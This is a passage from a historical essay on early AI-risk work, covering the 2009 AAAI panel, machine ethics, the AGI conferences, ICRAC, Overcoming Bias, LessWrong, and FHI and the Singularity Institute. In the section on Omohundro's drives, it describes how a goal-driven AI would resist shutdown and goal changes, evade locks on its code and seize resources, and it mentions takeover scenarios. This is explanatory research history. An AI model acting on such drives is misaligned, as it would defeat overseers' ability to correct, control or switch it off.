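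Horvitz told The New York Times that AAAI would have to make "some sort of statement or assessment" sooner or later (*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, 2009). More and more people were worried about intelligent machines, and he compared some technologists' ideas to the Rapture, the sudden ascent of Christian believers to heaven. The panel was therefore partly a response to claims like those of Kurzweil and the Singularity Institute.

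The panel had 23 members besides the chairs. David McAllester, Milind Tambe and David Waltz led its three subgroups. The others were Margaret Boden, Craig Boutilier, Greg Cooper, Tom Dean, Tom Dietterich, Oren Etzioni, Barbara Grosz, Toru Ishida, Sarit Kraus, Alan Mackworth, Sheila McIlraith, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, David Parkes, Edwina Rissland, Diana Spears, Peter Stone, Sebastian Thrun, Manuela Veloso and Michael Wellman. All were established researchers, and none worked for the Singularity Institute or FHI.

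McAllester's subgroup examined the pace of AI and concerns about control, and Waltz's examined ethical and legal questions. AAAI called Tambe's subgroup "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", but the chairs' interim report of August 2009 instead lists a subgroup on "Shorter-Term Challenges". The panel may have found more to say about near-term problems.

After several months of discussion by email and phone, 19 of the 25 met at the Asilomar conference grounds in California on 21 and 22 February 2009. The New York Times gave the date as 25 February, but AAAI's dates are more likely to be right because they come from the caption to its own group photograph. The chairs chose Asilomar partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, though the chairs did not think AI was as urgent. The biologists had just learned to alter genetic material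 and had halted some experiments over possible biohazards, while AI researchers often complained that their progress was disappointing.

In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. McAllester's subgroup thought futurists and novelists focused on radical outcomes and overlooked practical problems. It suggested that AI scientists explain to the public how unlikely those outcomes were.

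The same subgroup still wanted more research on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems". Verifying a system means showing, by proof or systematic testing, that it will stay within set limits. Some panelists also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" that separated its possible forms, so that researchers could study how likely and dangerous each one was. Yudkowsky and Hanson had debated much the same question at length a few months earlier, but Horvitz and Selman did not mention them.

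The subgroup on shorter-term challenges recommended research on privacy and on machines that could explain their reasoning and hand control back to people smoothly. It also warned that criminals or hostile governments might use AI to study victims over a long period before attacking them, though the panel knew of no such case. Waltz's subgroup discussed who should be liable when an autonomous system makes a harmful mistake in medicine or in aiming a weapon. It also considered machines that simulate feelings. Horvitz had recently demonstrated a related program, which asked patients about their symptoms and replied with sympathy.

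Mitchell said he left Asilomar wanting to speak out about how much personal data companies and others were collecting. AAAI's page on the panel still has only the chairs' report, so the final report they promised probably never appeared.

### Whether a sceptical review counts as work on the risk

The panel should count even though it thought the danger was small. An engineer who inspects a bridge and finds it sound has still worked on its safety. Counting only people who already believed in the danger would leave the Singularity Institute with few rivals simply because of how the question was asked.

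A better reason to rate the panel low is that it did little on this subject. Its members had other jobs, discussed AI's future for some months, and met for two days. Only one of the three subgroups dealt with loss of control, and AAAI does not seem to have paid anyone to do the research this subgroup recommended.

The interim report also gives outsiders very little to check. Horvitz and Selman wrote that scientists should share the "rationale" for their comfort, but hardly explained it beyond remarking that progress had been slow. Slow progress is a reason to think that superhuman machines are far off, but it doesn't show that people could control them once they existed. Hillerbrand, Ord and Sandberg had just pointed out that a low estimate of risk is only as reliable as the argument behind it.

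AAAI therefore worked on AI risk in the narrow sense only occasionally. It did more on AI risk in the broad sense, through the panel's other two subgroups and a symposium on machine ethics, but this work was also occasional because nobody was paid to continue it.

Some mainstream researchers took the narrow risk more seriously than the panel did. In December 2009 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published the third edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, it was the first edition to mention Friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky.

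### Machine ethics

Waldrop introduced the term "machine ethics" in 1987, arguing that intelligent machines would embody values whether or not their programmers intended it, so people should choose those values carefully. AAAI's symposium in autumn 2005 set out the scope of the field. Its best-known book of the decade was *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong* (2008), by Wendell Wallach, who worked at a bioethics centre at Yale, and Colin Allen of Indiana University. The book's publicity called it the first to examine how to build artificial moral agents, though Hall's *Beyond AI*, published a year earlier, may have done so first.

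Machine ethicists ask how a machine should make moral decisions. For example, a robot might remind a patient to take medicine. If the patient refuses, the robot could accept the refusal, ask again later, or tell a doctor. Its designers could write a rule, have the robot weigh the benefits and harms, or train it on nurses' decisions. With any of these methods, they can test the robot, watch for mistakes, and change the program.

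People who worry about superintelligence doubt that designers could still do this, because such a machine might resist correction or lose its original values while rewriting itself. A single serious mistake could also leave no chance to try again. Teaching a machine to treat patients well doesn't solve these problems. A machine that always accepted correction, meanwhile, might be under control but still have poor moral judgement.

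Machine ethics and AI risk research overlap on the question of which values a machine should serve. Coherent extrapolated volition is one proposed answer, so it belongs to both fields. But a machine ethicist can make progress on how a machine should handle a patient's medicine without taking a position on whether machines will ever surpass people.

Machine ethics was a field, not an organization, and no institution in the 2000s seems to have had it as its main purpose. Universities paid its researchers, who kept publishing for several years, so their combined work resembles a programme in the broad sense, though in the narrow sense it was occasional.

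### The first AGI conference

Most AI researchers then worked on narrow tasks, such as recognizing speech. Goertzel and several academics started a conference for people who wanted to build machines with general intelligence. The first, AGI-08, took place at the University of Memphis in March 2008. Stan Franklin, a professor there, chaired the organizing committee. It also included Goertzel and Bruce Klein from the company Novamente, Pei Wang of Temple University, and two of Franklin's Memphis colleagues.

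Six months earlier, an announcement by Klein (2007) in *CFP* listed the sponsors as the university, the FedEx Institute of Technology, the Institute for Intelligent Systems, the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute, Novamente, Atlantis Blue and AAAI. The Singularity Institute was not on the list, although Goertzel was its director of research.

AGI-08 ended with a workshop on the social and ethical implications of AGI. The conference's organizers thought that earlier meetings on the subject had not always paid enough attention to the science. Hugo de Garis spoke about "The Artilect War", a conflict over whether to build godlike machines, and Hall gave a talk called "Engineering Utopia". The workshop is mainly remembered for a ten-minute talk by Steve Omohundro.

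### Omohundro's argument

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that a machine with a harmless goal could still do harm. He defined "drives" as tendencies that will be present in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers explicitly counteract them. In his talk, he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

He began by defining an intelligent system as one that has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. The kind of goal and the kind of software don't matter.

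A chess robot that finds a better way to search for moves will play better in every later game, so it has a strong reason to improve its own program. But if it accidentally changed its goal, the change would make it play all those games badly by its current standards. It therefore has reason to study itself and state its goal exactly before it alters anything. Omohundro thought it would be hopeless to lock the robot out of its own code, because the robot would treat the lock as another problem to solve and might build a second machine to run the forbidden calculations.

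Omohundro then used a result from economics, the expected utility theorem. To find the expected utility of an action a, the agent takes the value that its utility function U gives each possible outcome, multiplies it by the probability of that outcome if it takes the action, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = P(o1|a) × U(o1) + P(o2|a) × U(o2) + …

In Omohundro's version of the theorem, an agent that doesn't act as if it were maximizing such a sum can lose resources for nothing. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles without ever being better off. Business rivals and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that others already exploit. A machine that can inspect its own design could look for every possible weakness, so Omohundro expected it to become more and more like the perfectly rational agent of economic theory.

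A rational robot whose utility function counted only chess wins would be dangerous because it would give no weight to anything else. If it expected to win 1,000 more games by staying on and none after being switched off, any action that made a switch-off one percentage point less likely would be worth ten games to it, and its owner's wishes would not count against that action. The robot would also have reason to stop people from changing its utility function, since it would win less chess if it came to prefer draughts. And it would have reason to gather space, matter and energy, which help with almost any goal, regardless of whom this hurt.

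Omohundro considered some exceptions. Carl Shulman, who later worked for the Singularity Institute, had suggested to him that a machine in a conflict might gain by giving itself a real desire for revenge, because enemies who could see this desire would be less likely to attack. Omohundro also explained when wireheading would occur. A robot whose goal is to raise the number in its win counter can change the number directly. If its goal is to win actual games, it gains nothing by changing the counter and has reason to protect it from tampering.

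Yudkowsky and Bostrom had already written that a machine might resist changes to its goals. Omohundro gave a general argument for this and extended it to self-protection and the pursuit of resources. Yudkowsky's case needed, among other things, a reason to think that most goals would be dangerous in a powerful machine, and Omohundro's paper supplied one. Bostrom later defended the idea under the name "instrumental convergence".

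A contributor to Responsible Intelligent Systems objected in *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) that a chess program's goals mean nothing outside the search space its programmers defined. The program only compares moves on a board, so extra computing power will never lead it to consider stopping its owner. This is correct for ordinary chess programs. But Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, described a system that acts in the world and can predict the effects of its actions, and its owner would be part of the world it reasons about. Omohundro's argument therefore applies only if people build such systems.

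The theorem also allows any utility function, including one that puts a high value on obeying people, so it doesn't show by itself that a rational machine would be dangerous. Omohundro would probably have agreed, since he said the drives appear unless designers counteract them and ended by calling for machines with human values. He did not explain how to build those values in.

Omohundro gave his affiliation as Self-Aware Systems in Palo Alto, which was also the name of his website. It seems to have been mainly a name for his own work, so its status as a separate organization is doubtful. If it does count, it was a small AI risk organization in the narrow sense, alongside the Singularity Institute, and did at least occasional work on the subject.

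### The AGI-09 workshop and survey

The second conference, AGI-09, took place in Arlington, Virginia, from 6 to 9 March 2009. It had about 100 participants, according to Documenting the Coming Singularity (2009). AAAI cooperated again, and sponsors paid $10,000, $2,000 or $1,000 each. The price list in AGI-09's *Call For Papers* puts Kurzweil in the $2,000 tier and Novamente, Rick Schwall, the investor Joi Ito's Joi Labs and a University of Tennessee laboratory in the $1,000 tier.

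This time the workshop lasted a full day. The call for papers, AGI-09's *The Future of AI*, asked whether self-improving robots could take power and dominate human society, and whether people would have a duty to obey machines wiser than they were. James Albus was to speak about how people would earn an income if machines did all the work, and the organizers planned a panel on "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump from human-level to far greater intelligence.

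Selmer Bringsjord gave a talk called "Unethical but Rule-Bound Robots Would Kill Us All". Judging by the titles, the afternoon programme had 110 minutes on the ethics of AGI and 90 minutes on how to build it.

Ben Goertzel, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 of the participants. They adapted their questions from earlier surveys of experts, including one on how airborne particles affect the climate. Baum mentions no funder in *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page* (Baum 2010), so the three may have done the work without a grant. Eleven of the 21 worked or studied at universities, six of them as doctoral students, and all but four said they were doing AI research.

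One milestone in the survey was the Turing test, which a machine passes if its conversation convinces people that it is human. The median estimates were a 10 percent chance that a machine would pass by 2020, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*.

The survey also asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first machine to pass the test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that four people put the probability above 60 percent in all three cases, while the other answers varied widely. Several participants were more afraid of the machine itself, and others of the people who would control it.

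These answers came less than two weeks after the AAAI panel had met at Asilomar and discounted the danger. The two groups were very different. AI Impacts warns that the respondents, who were at a conference on building AGI, were probably more optimistic than most experts about how soon it would arrive. In a 2006 poll of academic AI researchers, most of whom did not work on AGI, 41 percent thought that computers would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent thought it would take more than 50 years. Researchers with either opinion had little reason to study how to control a superintelligence, which may explain much of the panel's scepticism.

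The conferences' main purpose was to create AGI. The *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* call the series the only major one devoted "wholly and specifically" to that aim. Their work on AI risk was occasional, consisting of a yearly workshop and one survey. However, Omohundro's paper had more influence than most of what FHI published on AI that decade.

### Hibbard and Posner

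Bill Hibbard and Richard Posner wrote about superhuman machines outside any organization devoted to the subject. Hibbard published *Super-Intelligent Machines* in October 2002, and the next year he criticized the Singularity Institute for rejecting regulation. He spoke about open-source AI at the AGI-08 workshop and was still writing about the dangers in 2014. His work would have counted as a programme in the narrow sense if an institution had paid him to do it.

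Posner wrote about AI only occasionally, and *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) covers it as one of many kinds of disaster. MIRI pointed out in 2013 that he differed from Bostrom and Yudkowsky about why a machine might turn on people. He worried that it would become self-aware, reconsider its goals, and refuse to be "bossed around by a dumber species". Omohundro's argument implies instead that a machine would protect the goals it already has and do harm by pursuing them. Posner could still be right about a machine whose makers never gave it clear goals.

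### The International Committee for Robot Arms Control

In September 2009 four academics met in Sheffield, one of them by electronic link, and founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). They were the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann, and Peter Asaro and Rob Sparrow, who wrote about the ethics of technology. Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) recalled in *Armed military robots* that American military plans had included autonomous weapons since the early 2000s, and that governments had not discussed them internationally.

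ICRAC's founders wanted governments to discuss an arms control agreement. In their *Mission Statement* (2009), they proposed banning autonomous armed robots, because "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". They also wanted to keep nuclear weapons off all robotic vehicles, ban robot weapons in space, and limit the range and weapons of remotely controlled vehicles. One fear was that countries would go to war more readily if they could send machines.

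A year later the committee held a workshop in Berlin with money from the German Foundation for Peace Research and the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust. Twenty-one participants endorsed a longer statement, including Wallach, Allen and Mark Gubrud, who had warned Foresight's conference about AGI and war in 1997. Wallach and Allen later argued that building a robot that could act ethically in war would be harder than supporters of the idea admitted, and in this case they did not want the machine to make the moral decision.

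The Berlin statement mentions "the nightmare, so often foretold, of the loss of human control" over security and war. The signatories meant that governments might hand decisions about these matters to machines, although the phrase sounds like AI risk in the narrow sense. The machines would not have to be more intelligent than people or resist being switched off. ICRAC's work in 2009 therefore does not count as work on AI risk in the narrow sense, and the Berlin statement is at most an occasional contribution to it.

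In the broad sense, ICRAC is the clearest example of a dedicated organization. Its main purpose was preventing harm from autonomous weapons, and it had no other line of work. It was still producing results in 2012, when it joined Human Rights Watch and other groups in forming a coalition that launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots the next year. The main reservation is that its founders had university jobs and there is no sign that it employed anyone in 2009. It was also founded only four months before the decade ended.

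## How the institutions divided the work and cooperated

The AAAI panel included nobody from the Singularity Institute or FHI, but those two institutes worked together throughout the second half of the decade, sharing a blog, a book and several people. If they had agreed that the Singularity Institute would handle AI, FHI's small output on AI could reflect that agreement rather than a lack of effort.

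### Who founded Overcoming Bias

The first continuing project they shared was Overcoming Bias, a group blog about systematic mistakes in reasoning. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias*, Robin Hanson wrote the first post, "How To Join", dated 20 November 2006. In that post, Hanson called the forum "brought to you by the Future of Humanity Institute" and asked prospective contributors to send him an essay.

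Sources disagree about who founded the blog. Timelines credits Yudkowsky, while *Timeline of the rationality community*, another page on the same wiki, credits Hanson. *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a notice from three days after the first post, credits a group that included Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

Evidence from people who were involved indicates that Hanson founded Overcoming Bias, with FHI's backing, and that Yudkowsky was one of its first contributors. *Overcoming Bias dot com = Robin Hanson's group blog on truth discovery*, written at the launch by one of the 14 original authors, describes the project as Hanson opening a group blog. The original About page of LessWrong says Yudkowsky began blogging "under the chief editorship of Robin Hanson", and Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong later, had no reason to play down his own part. The confusion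 probably arose because the two wrote most of the posts, as Overcoming Bias' *About* page confirms.

FHI staff also wrote for the blog. An early list of 21 contributors in *Timeline of the rationality community* includes Bostrom and three of his first four researchers, Sandberg, Roache and Shackel. Later, according to *Misc Meta*, Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong were among the eight people who had written at least ten posts. But FHI employed neither of the blog's main authors. Hanson recalled becoming a research associate there, an unpaid position, at about the time he started blogging. Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute.

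Yudkowsky used the blog to teach rationality, still hoping to attract people who could work on AI. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he turned to this after failing to teach people Bayes' theorem and then making less progress on AI safety than he wanted. Sotala estimates that the resulting Sequences came to about a million words. The Singularity Institute's main researcher was thus looking for recruits on a blog that carried the name of FHI, an Oxford institute. FHI probably did not set it up for recruiting, since the blog's subject was human error and AI came up only occasionally.

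### The debate about the intelligence explosion

AI became the main subject for a few weeks in November and December 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated how an intelligence explosion might happen. Both assumed that machines could help improve machines, but they disagreed about whether a single project could get far enough ahead of all the others to take over the world. Yudkowsky called this question "local vs. global takeoff".

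Hanson began by noting that better tools help people make still better tools, and that sometimes a set of tools improves together very quickly. He wrote that no more than three such bursts in all of history had substantially changed how fast the world economy grew. He then imagined UberTool, a company that keeps its improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries, and asked what evidence would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

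Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better ones. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have had such a head start on such an important technology. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, his team dispersed, and it never came close to displacing anyone. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a single AI, or a small team of AIs, would be an exception.

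He also listed the conditions that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. A lead grows if each win makes the next one easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if information leaks, if competitors use common standards, or if they own shares in one another. Today's form of life seems to have wiped out all others, but farming and industry spread among many groups because ideas had become easier to copy. Anyone afraid of a single dominant AI should therefore encourage the conditions that let others catch up.

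Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list and added to it in a reply reprinted with the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). His most important addition was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. An AI that designs a better AI improves the designer itself, whereas Engelbart's mouse didn't make Engelbart any cleverer. Yudkowsky thought this kind of feedback explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

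Suppose a project takes a year to double its own speed. If every later doubling takes the same amount of work, the next will take six months and the one after that three, so all the later doublings will fit into the second year. But if each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, each will take a full year, and competitors will have time to copy the project.

Engelbart's failure supports Hanson less than it first seems to. Engelbart's team still had to think with ordinary brains, which its tools did not improve, and an AI able to improve its own thinking would not have that limit. Yudkowsky's examples also have a weakness, because human brains evolved and were not engineered, so their success is little evidence of how quickly a designed machine would improve. Neither side could measure how hard each further improvement to an AI would be, and the debate ended without agreement.

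Friendly AI work is most urgent if one machine could outgrow all the others, and less so if competition and law could restrain many similar machines, as Hall also hoped. Yudkowsky objected when Hanson used "unfriendly" for any competitor that dominates the others, because he meant the word to describe a machine's values and behaviour. He thought a machine far stronger than everyone else could still be Friendly. Hanson apologized and changed the sentence.

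The debate was about AI risk in the narrow sense and was one of the decade's most detailed discussions of the subject. James Miller and Carl Shulman contributed as guest authors. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in 2011, and MIRI published the whole exchange as a book two years later. FHI can claim some credit for providing the forum, but the debate was occasional work for it. The Singularity Institute paid Yudkowsky, while according to Overcoming Bias, none of the blog's supporting organizations had paid its authors to blog. That statement dates from after Yudkowsky had left, so it is evidence only about Hanson and later authors.

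### LessWrong

The domain lesswrong.com was registered on 10 December 2008, while the debate was still going on. The site opened for testing in February 2009 and let ordinary users post from early March. Its first material was Yudkowsky's old posts, and after he moved to the site, Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

The best evidence that the institutes planned together comes from this period. According to *Timeline of the rationality community*, Yudkowsky wrote on 26 February that "further discussion among Robin, Nick, and myself" had changed some of the plans for the two sites. "Nick" is almost certainly Bostrom, the director of FHI. He therefore helped decide what LessWrong would be, though the plans were for two websites, not a research programme.

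Both institutes later claimed credit for LessWrong. The site's original About page said that FHI had "brought" it to readers, in nearly the same words as the first post on Overcoming Bias. It did not mention the Singularity Institute as a sponsor. By December 2011 the site named both institutes, according to *Futurists blogging about thinking* (2011). Sotala was not sure what FHI had contributed, and a commenter told him it was "primarily endorsement, a link", together with Hanson's writing on Overcoming Bias. The company Trike Apps hosted and maintained the site.

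On this evidence, Yudkowsky, and therefore the Singularity Institute, deserves most of the credit. But LessWrong was not mainly an AI project in 2009. Its stated subject was "the art of human rationality", and *Timeline of the rationality community* mentions a ban on discussing the Singularity Institute and Friendly AI when the site began. Even so, the site had more than a million unique visitors by the end of 2010, and some of them later worked on AI risk.

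### *Global Catastrophic Risks*

Bostrom and the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković, a research associate of FHI, edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008. Yudkowsky wrote two of its 22 chapters, one on the danger from AI and one on biases that distort judgement of large risks. According to Timelines, he worked on them in 2005, so he was writing for Bostrom before Overcoming Bias existed.

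Several other contributors came from organizations in the table of candidates, and no other project of the decade brought so many of these people together. James Hughes of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies wrote about apocalyptic beliefs, Phoenix and Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology about nanotechnology, and Hanson about social collapse. Frank Wilczek, who was on the Lifeboat Foundation's advisory board, discussed whether physics experiments could destroy the world. Richard Posner wrote about public policy.

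Yudkowsky's chapter was the only one in the book mainly about AI. The others covered subjects such as volcanoes, asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war. FHI supplied an editor, a subject that academics would accept, and a link to a respected publisher, while the Singularity Institute supplied the chapter on AI. Editors of academic collections usually ask outside specialists to write most of the chapters, and Bostrom gave nuclear war to a specialist too, so this may have been ordinary editorial practice rather than a division of labour between the two institutions.

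The Oxford conference of July 2008 followed the same pattern. It covered several kinds of catastrophe. Sandberg, who lists Yudkowsky among the speakers, calls it an important milestone in building an academic community around such risks. The participants took AI more seriously than its share of the programme suggests. In an informal survey at the conference, the median estimate of the chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent, and no other single cause had a higher estimate. The respondents had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes, so the figure shows what this community believed but is poor evidence of the real probability.

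### Shared people and joint papers

The same few people appear in many of the organizations. The table lists those whose connections are easiest to confirm.

| Person | Main position | Connections with other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Director of FHI | Co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Researcher at the Singularity Institute | Foresight donor; wrote for Overcoming Bias and for FHI's book |
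| Robin Hanson | Economist at George Mason University | FHI research associate; helped create the Foresight Exchange |
| Carl Shulman | Researcher at the Singularity Institute by 2009 | Wrote for Overcoming Bias; discussed AI drives with Omohundro |
| Ben Goertzel | The Singularity Institute's director of research, 2007–2010 | Ran Novamente; helped organize the AGI conferences |
| J. Storrs Hall | Fellow of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing | President of Foresight from 2009; wrote for the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology |
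| James Hughes | Sociologist at Trinity College | Co-founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies; wrote for FHI's book |

According to Closer To Truth's short biography *Robin Hanson*, Hanson was involved in creating the Foresight Exchange, a market in which people bet on future events, for the Foresight Institute. He therefore had links with Foresight as well as with FHI and Yudkowsky. The Singularity Institute supported the World Transhumanist Association directly by sponsoring its annual conference, TransVision, in 2004 and again in 2005, when it took place in Caracas.

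Joint research papers came after the blog and the book. The clearest early example is "Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity" (2010), by Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Sandberg of FHI. They asked what would happen if computers became powerful enough for human-level AI before anyone knew how to write the program. When someone did write it, enough hardware would already exist to run many copies, so an intelligence explosion could be more sudden. If hardware were the last obstacle instead, progress would probably be more gradual. The paper takes up the question that Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated two years earlier.

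Bostrom and Yudkowsky also wrote a chapter together, "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", which circulated as a draft in 2011 and appeared in a handbook in 2014. They may have begun it by 2010. Researchers from the two institutes do not seem to have published a joint paper before 2010. In the 2000s the institutes cooperated by sharing places to publish and speak, but did their research separately.

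### Sotala's comparison

In his 2011 comparison, Sotala counted only what each institute had produced from 2008 to 2010 and left out successful fundraising and new staff. His figures for FHI came from its own achievement report. The Singularity Institute had no such report, so he used its blog and publication list. He took citation counts from Google Scholar without removing self-citations.

| Measure | FHI | Singularity Institute |
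|---|---|---|
| Papers | 22 highlighted journal articles | 15 papers |
| Citations of those papers | 59, with 39 to a single paper | 1 |
| Other writing | 34 book chapters; the brain emulation roadmap, with 15 citations | The Sequences |
| Lectures | 95 | Not counted, but far fewer |
| Media appearances | About 100 since January 2009 | Not counted, but far fewer |
| Annual income | About $711,000 (October 2008 to September 2009) | $426,000 (2008); $628,000 (2009) |
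| Staff | Two researchers for half of the period | Three salaried people in 2008 and in 2009 |

FHI also reported advising 23 groups or events on policy, including the British Home Office and an American intelligence research agency. The Singularity Institute's achievements included LessWrong, the Summits, OpenCog and The Uncertain Future, an online tool for estimating the probability of AI. Sotala thought FHI's achievements were "a lot more impressive overall", but added that FHI was less focused on AI.

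The incomes are less certain than they look in the table. A commenter estimated FHI's income by doubling the £231,000 it had received in donations. If the estimate is right, FHI's income was about a third higher than the Singularity Institute's average for 2008 and 2009. The commenter put salaries at only about £180,000 and asked where the rest had gone. Someone replied that FHI also had to pay for conferences, travel, pensions and the use of university buildings.

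A more serious problem with the citation counts is that most of the citations were to work on subjects other than AI risk. FHI's most cited paper was about cognitive enhancement, and a draft had been online since 2006, which gave other researchers extra time to cite it. Without that paper, FHI's total falls from 59 to 20. The next paper, "Probing the Improbable", had five citations and was about risk in general. Very few of the remaining citations, if any, can have been to work on AI risk in the narrow sense. The Singularity Institute's single citation was to "Superintelligence does not imply benevolence", which is directly about that risk. The counts for work on AI risk are too low to rank either institute above the other.

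Citation counts also leave out the Sequences, the Singularity Institute's largest piece of writing. Sotala thought the Sequences might have more impact than all the papers from both institutes together, but he had no way to measure it. One commenter pointed out that academic papers have an advantage over blog posts because other researchers can cite them and be taken seriously. The commenter also suspected that people give citations too much weight because they are easier to count than converts. Both points are fair. Sotala's comparison is good evidence that FHI was the more productive academic institute, but it can't show which institute did more about AI.

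### Whether anyone planned the division of labour

Muehlhauser answered Sotala by calling the two institutes "quite nicely complementary". FHI belonged to Oxford, so it could bring credibility and money to the study of existential risk. It produced peer-reviewed papers, academic books and conferences. The Singularity Institute was independent and could do "weird things" that a university would not. His examples were *Creating Friendly AI*, the Sequences, LessWrong, the Summits, and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a popular fan fiction that Yudkowsky began in 2010. He also said FHI studied a much broader range of subjects, while the Singularity Institute concentrated on AI risk and the reasoning skills needed to think about it.

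This describes the result well, though Muehlhauser did not say that anyone had agreed on the arrangement. He had an interest in presenting the institutes as partners, since his own looked weak in the figures. But he also praised FHI, saying he knew of no other philosophy institute that had published so much original and important work in such a short time.

Bostrom's explanation of FHI's range of subjects suggests that FHI did not deliberately leave AI to the Singularity Institute. He attributed the range to FHI's dependence on academic grants, and he thought it would be unfortunate if private donors held the resulting work against FHI. A sceptic in the same online discussion believed that only Bostrom, Sandberg and perhaps Hanson were doing research related to AI risk, and expected much less than half of any extra donation to go to such research. Bostrom replied that a "high fraction" of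 unrestricted money would support research that someone with the Singularity Institute's outlook would value. He said FHI would do more such work if it could afford to, and did not mention any decision to leave it to the Singularity Institute.

The institutes competed for donors, at least mildly. Sotala was choosing between them, and another commenter suggested splitting donations so that people wouldn't delay giving while they decided. An American who considered giving to FHI found that the money would have to go through a separate organization, and kept to an existing plan instead. But staff were not hostile about the competition. Shulman told potential donors what FHI could do with their money. He estimated that $200,000 would pay for a two-year research post, and that one in two or three people FHI hired would be as useful as Sandberg or Toby Ord.

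Some commenters under Sotala's post wanted the institutes to divide the work more deliberately. One proposed that the Singularity Institute hand its general work on existential risk to FHI and keep the theory of Friendly AI, with a rationality school training researchers for both. The commenter called part of this idea "fanciful". The proposal implies that the institutes had not already divided the work this way by 2011.

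The order of events also suggests that the division was unplanned. The Singularity Institute had chosen AI before FHI opened, and FHI's grants and appointment panels then favoured other subjects. When Bostrom's book on existential risk became a book on AI, he moved into the Singularity Institute's subject, and there is no sign of a boundary between the two institutes. They coordinated their websites and sometimes invited each other's people, but there is no sign that they agreed to divide the research. FHI's small output on AI in the 2000s therefore resulted from its funding and other interests, and a partnership doesn't excuse it.

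### How many independent sources of thought

Seven of the nine candidate organizations belonged to one network. The other two, AAAI and ICRAC, were mostly outside it, although AAAI cooperated with the AGI conferences that Goertzel helped to organize. Many members of those seven organizations read the same mailing lists, wrote for the same publications and cited one another, so although all seven mention the danger from AI, they probably did not judge independently that it is real.

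The two transhumanist associations relied largely on Bostrom for their ideas about AI risk, the Lifeboat Foundation on Yudkowsky, and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology on Hall. The main sources of original ideas were Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson and Hall.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom were not fully independent of each other. Bostrom had cited *Creating Friendly AI*, and the two largely agreed on why a superintelligence could be dangerous. Hanson and Hall knew this argument but reached different conclusions, Hanson from the economics of innovation and Hall from a theory of how morality evolves. Their disagreement is better evidence of independent thinking than agreement would have been. The seven organizations therefore produced about three lines of thought on AI risk: one that Yudkowsky and Bostrom largely shared, Hanson's, and Hall's.

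Three more independent thinkers, Omohundro, Hibbard and Posner, worked outside these organizations. Posner is the clearest example of independence, because he was apparently not influenced by Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Omohundro knew Shulman but based his argument on economic theory, not on Yudkowsky's writing.
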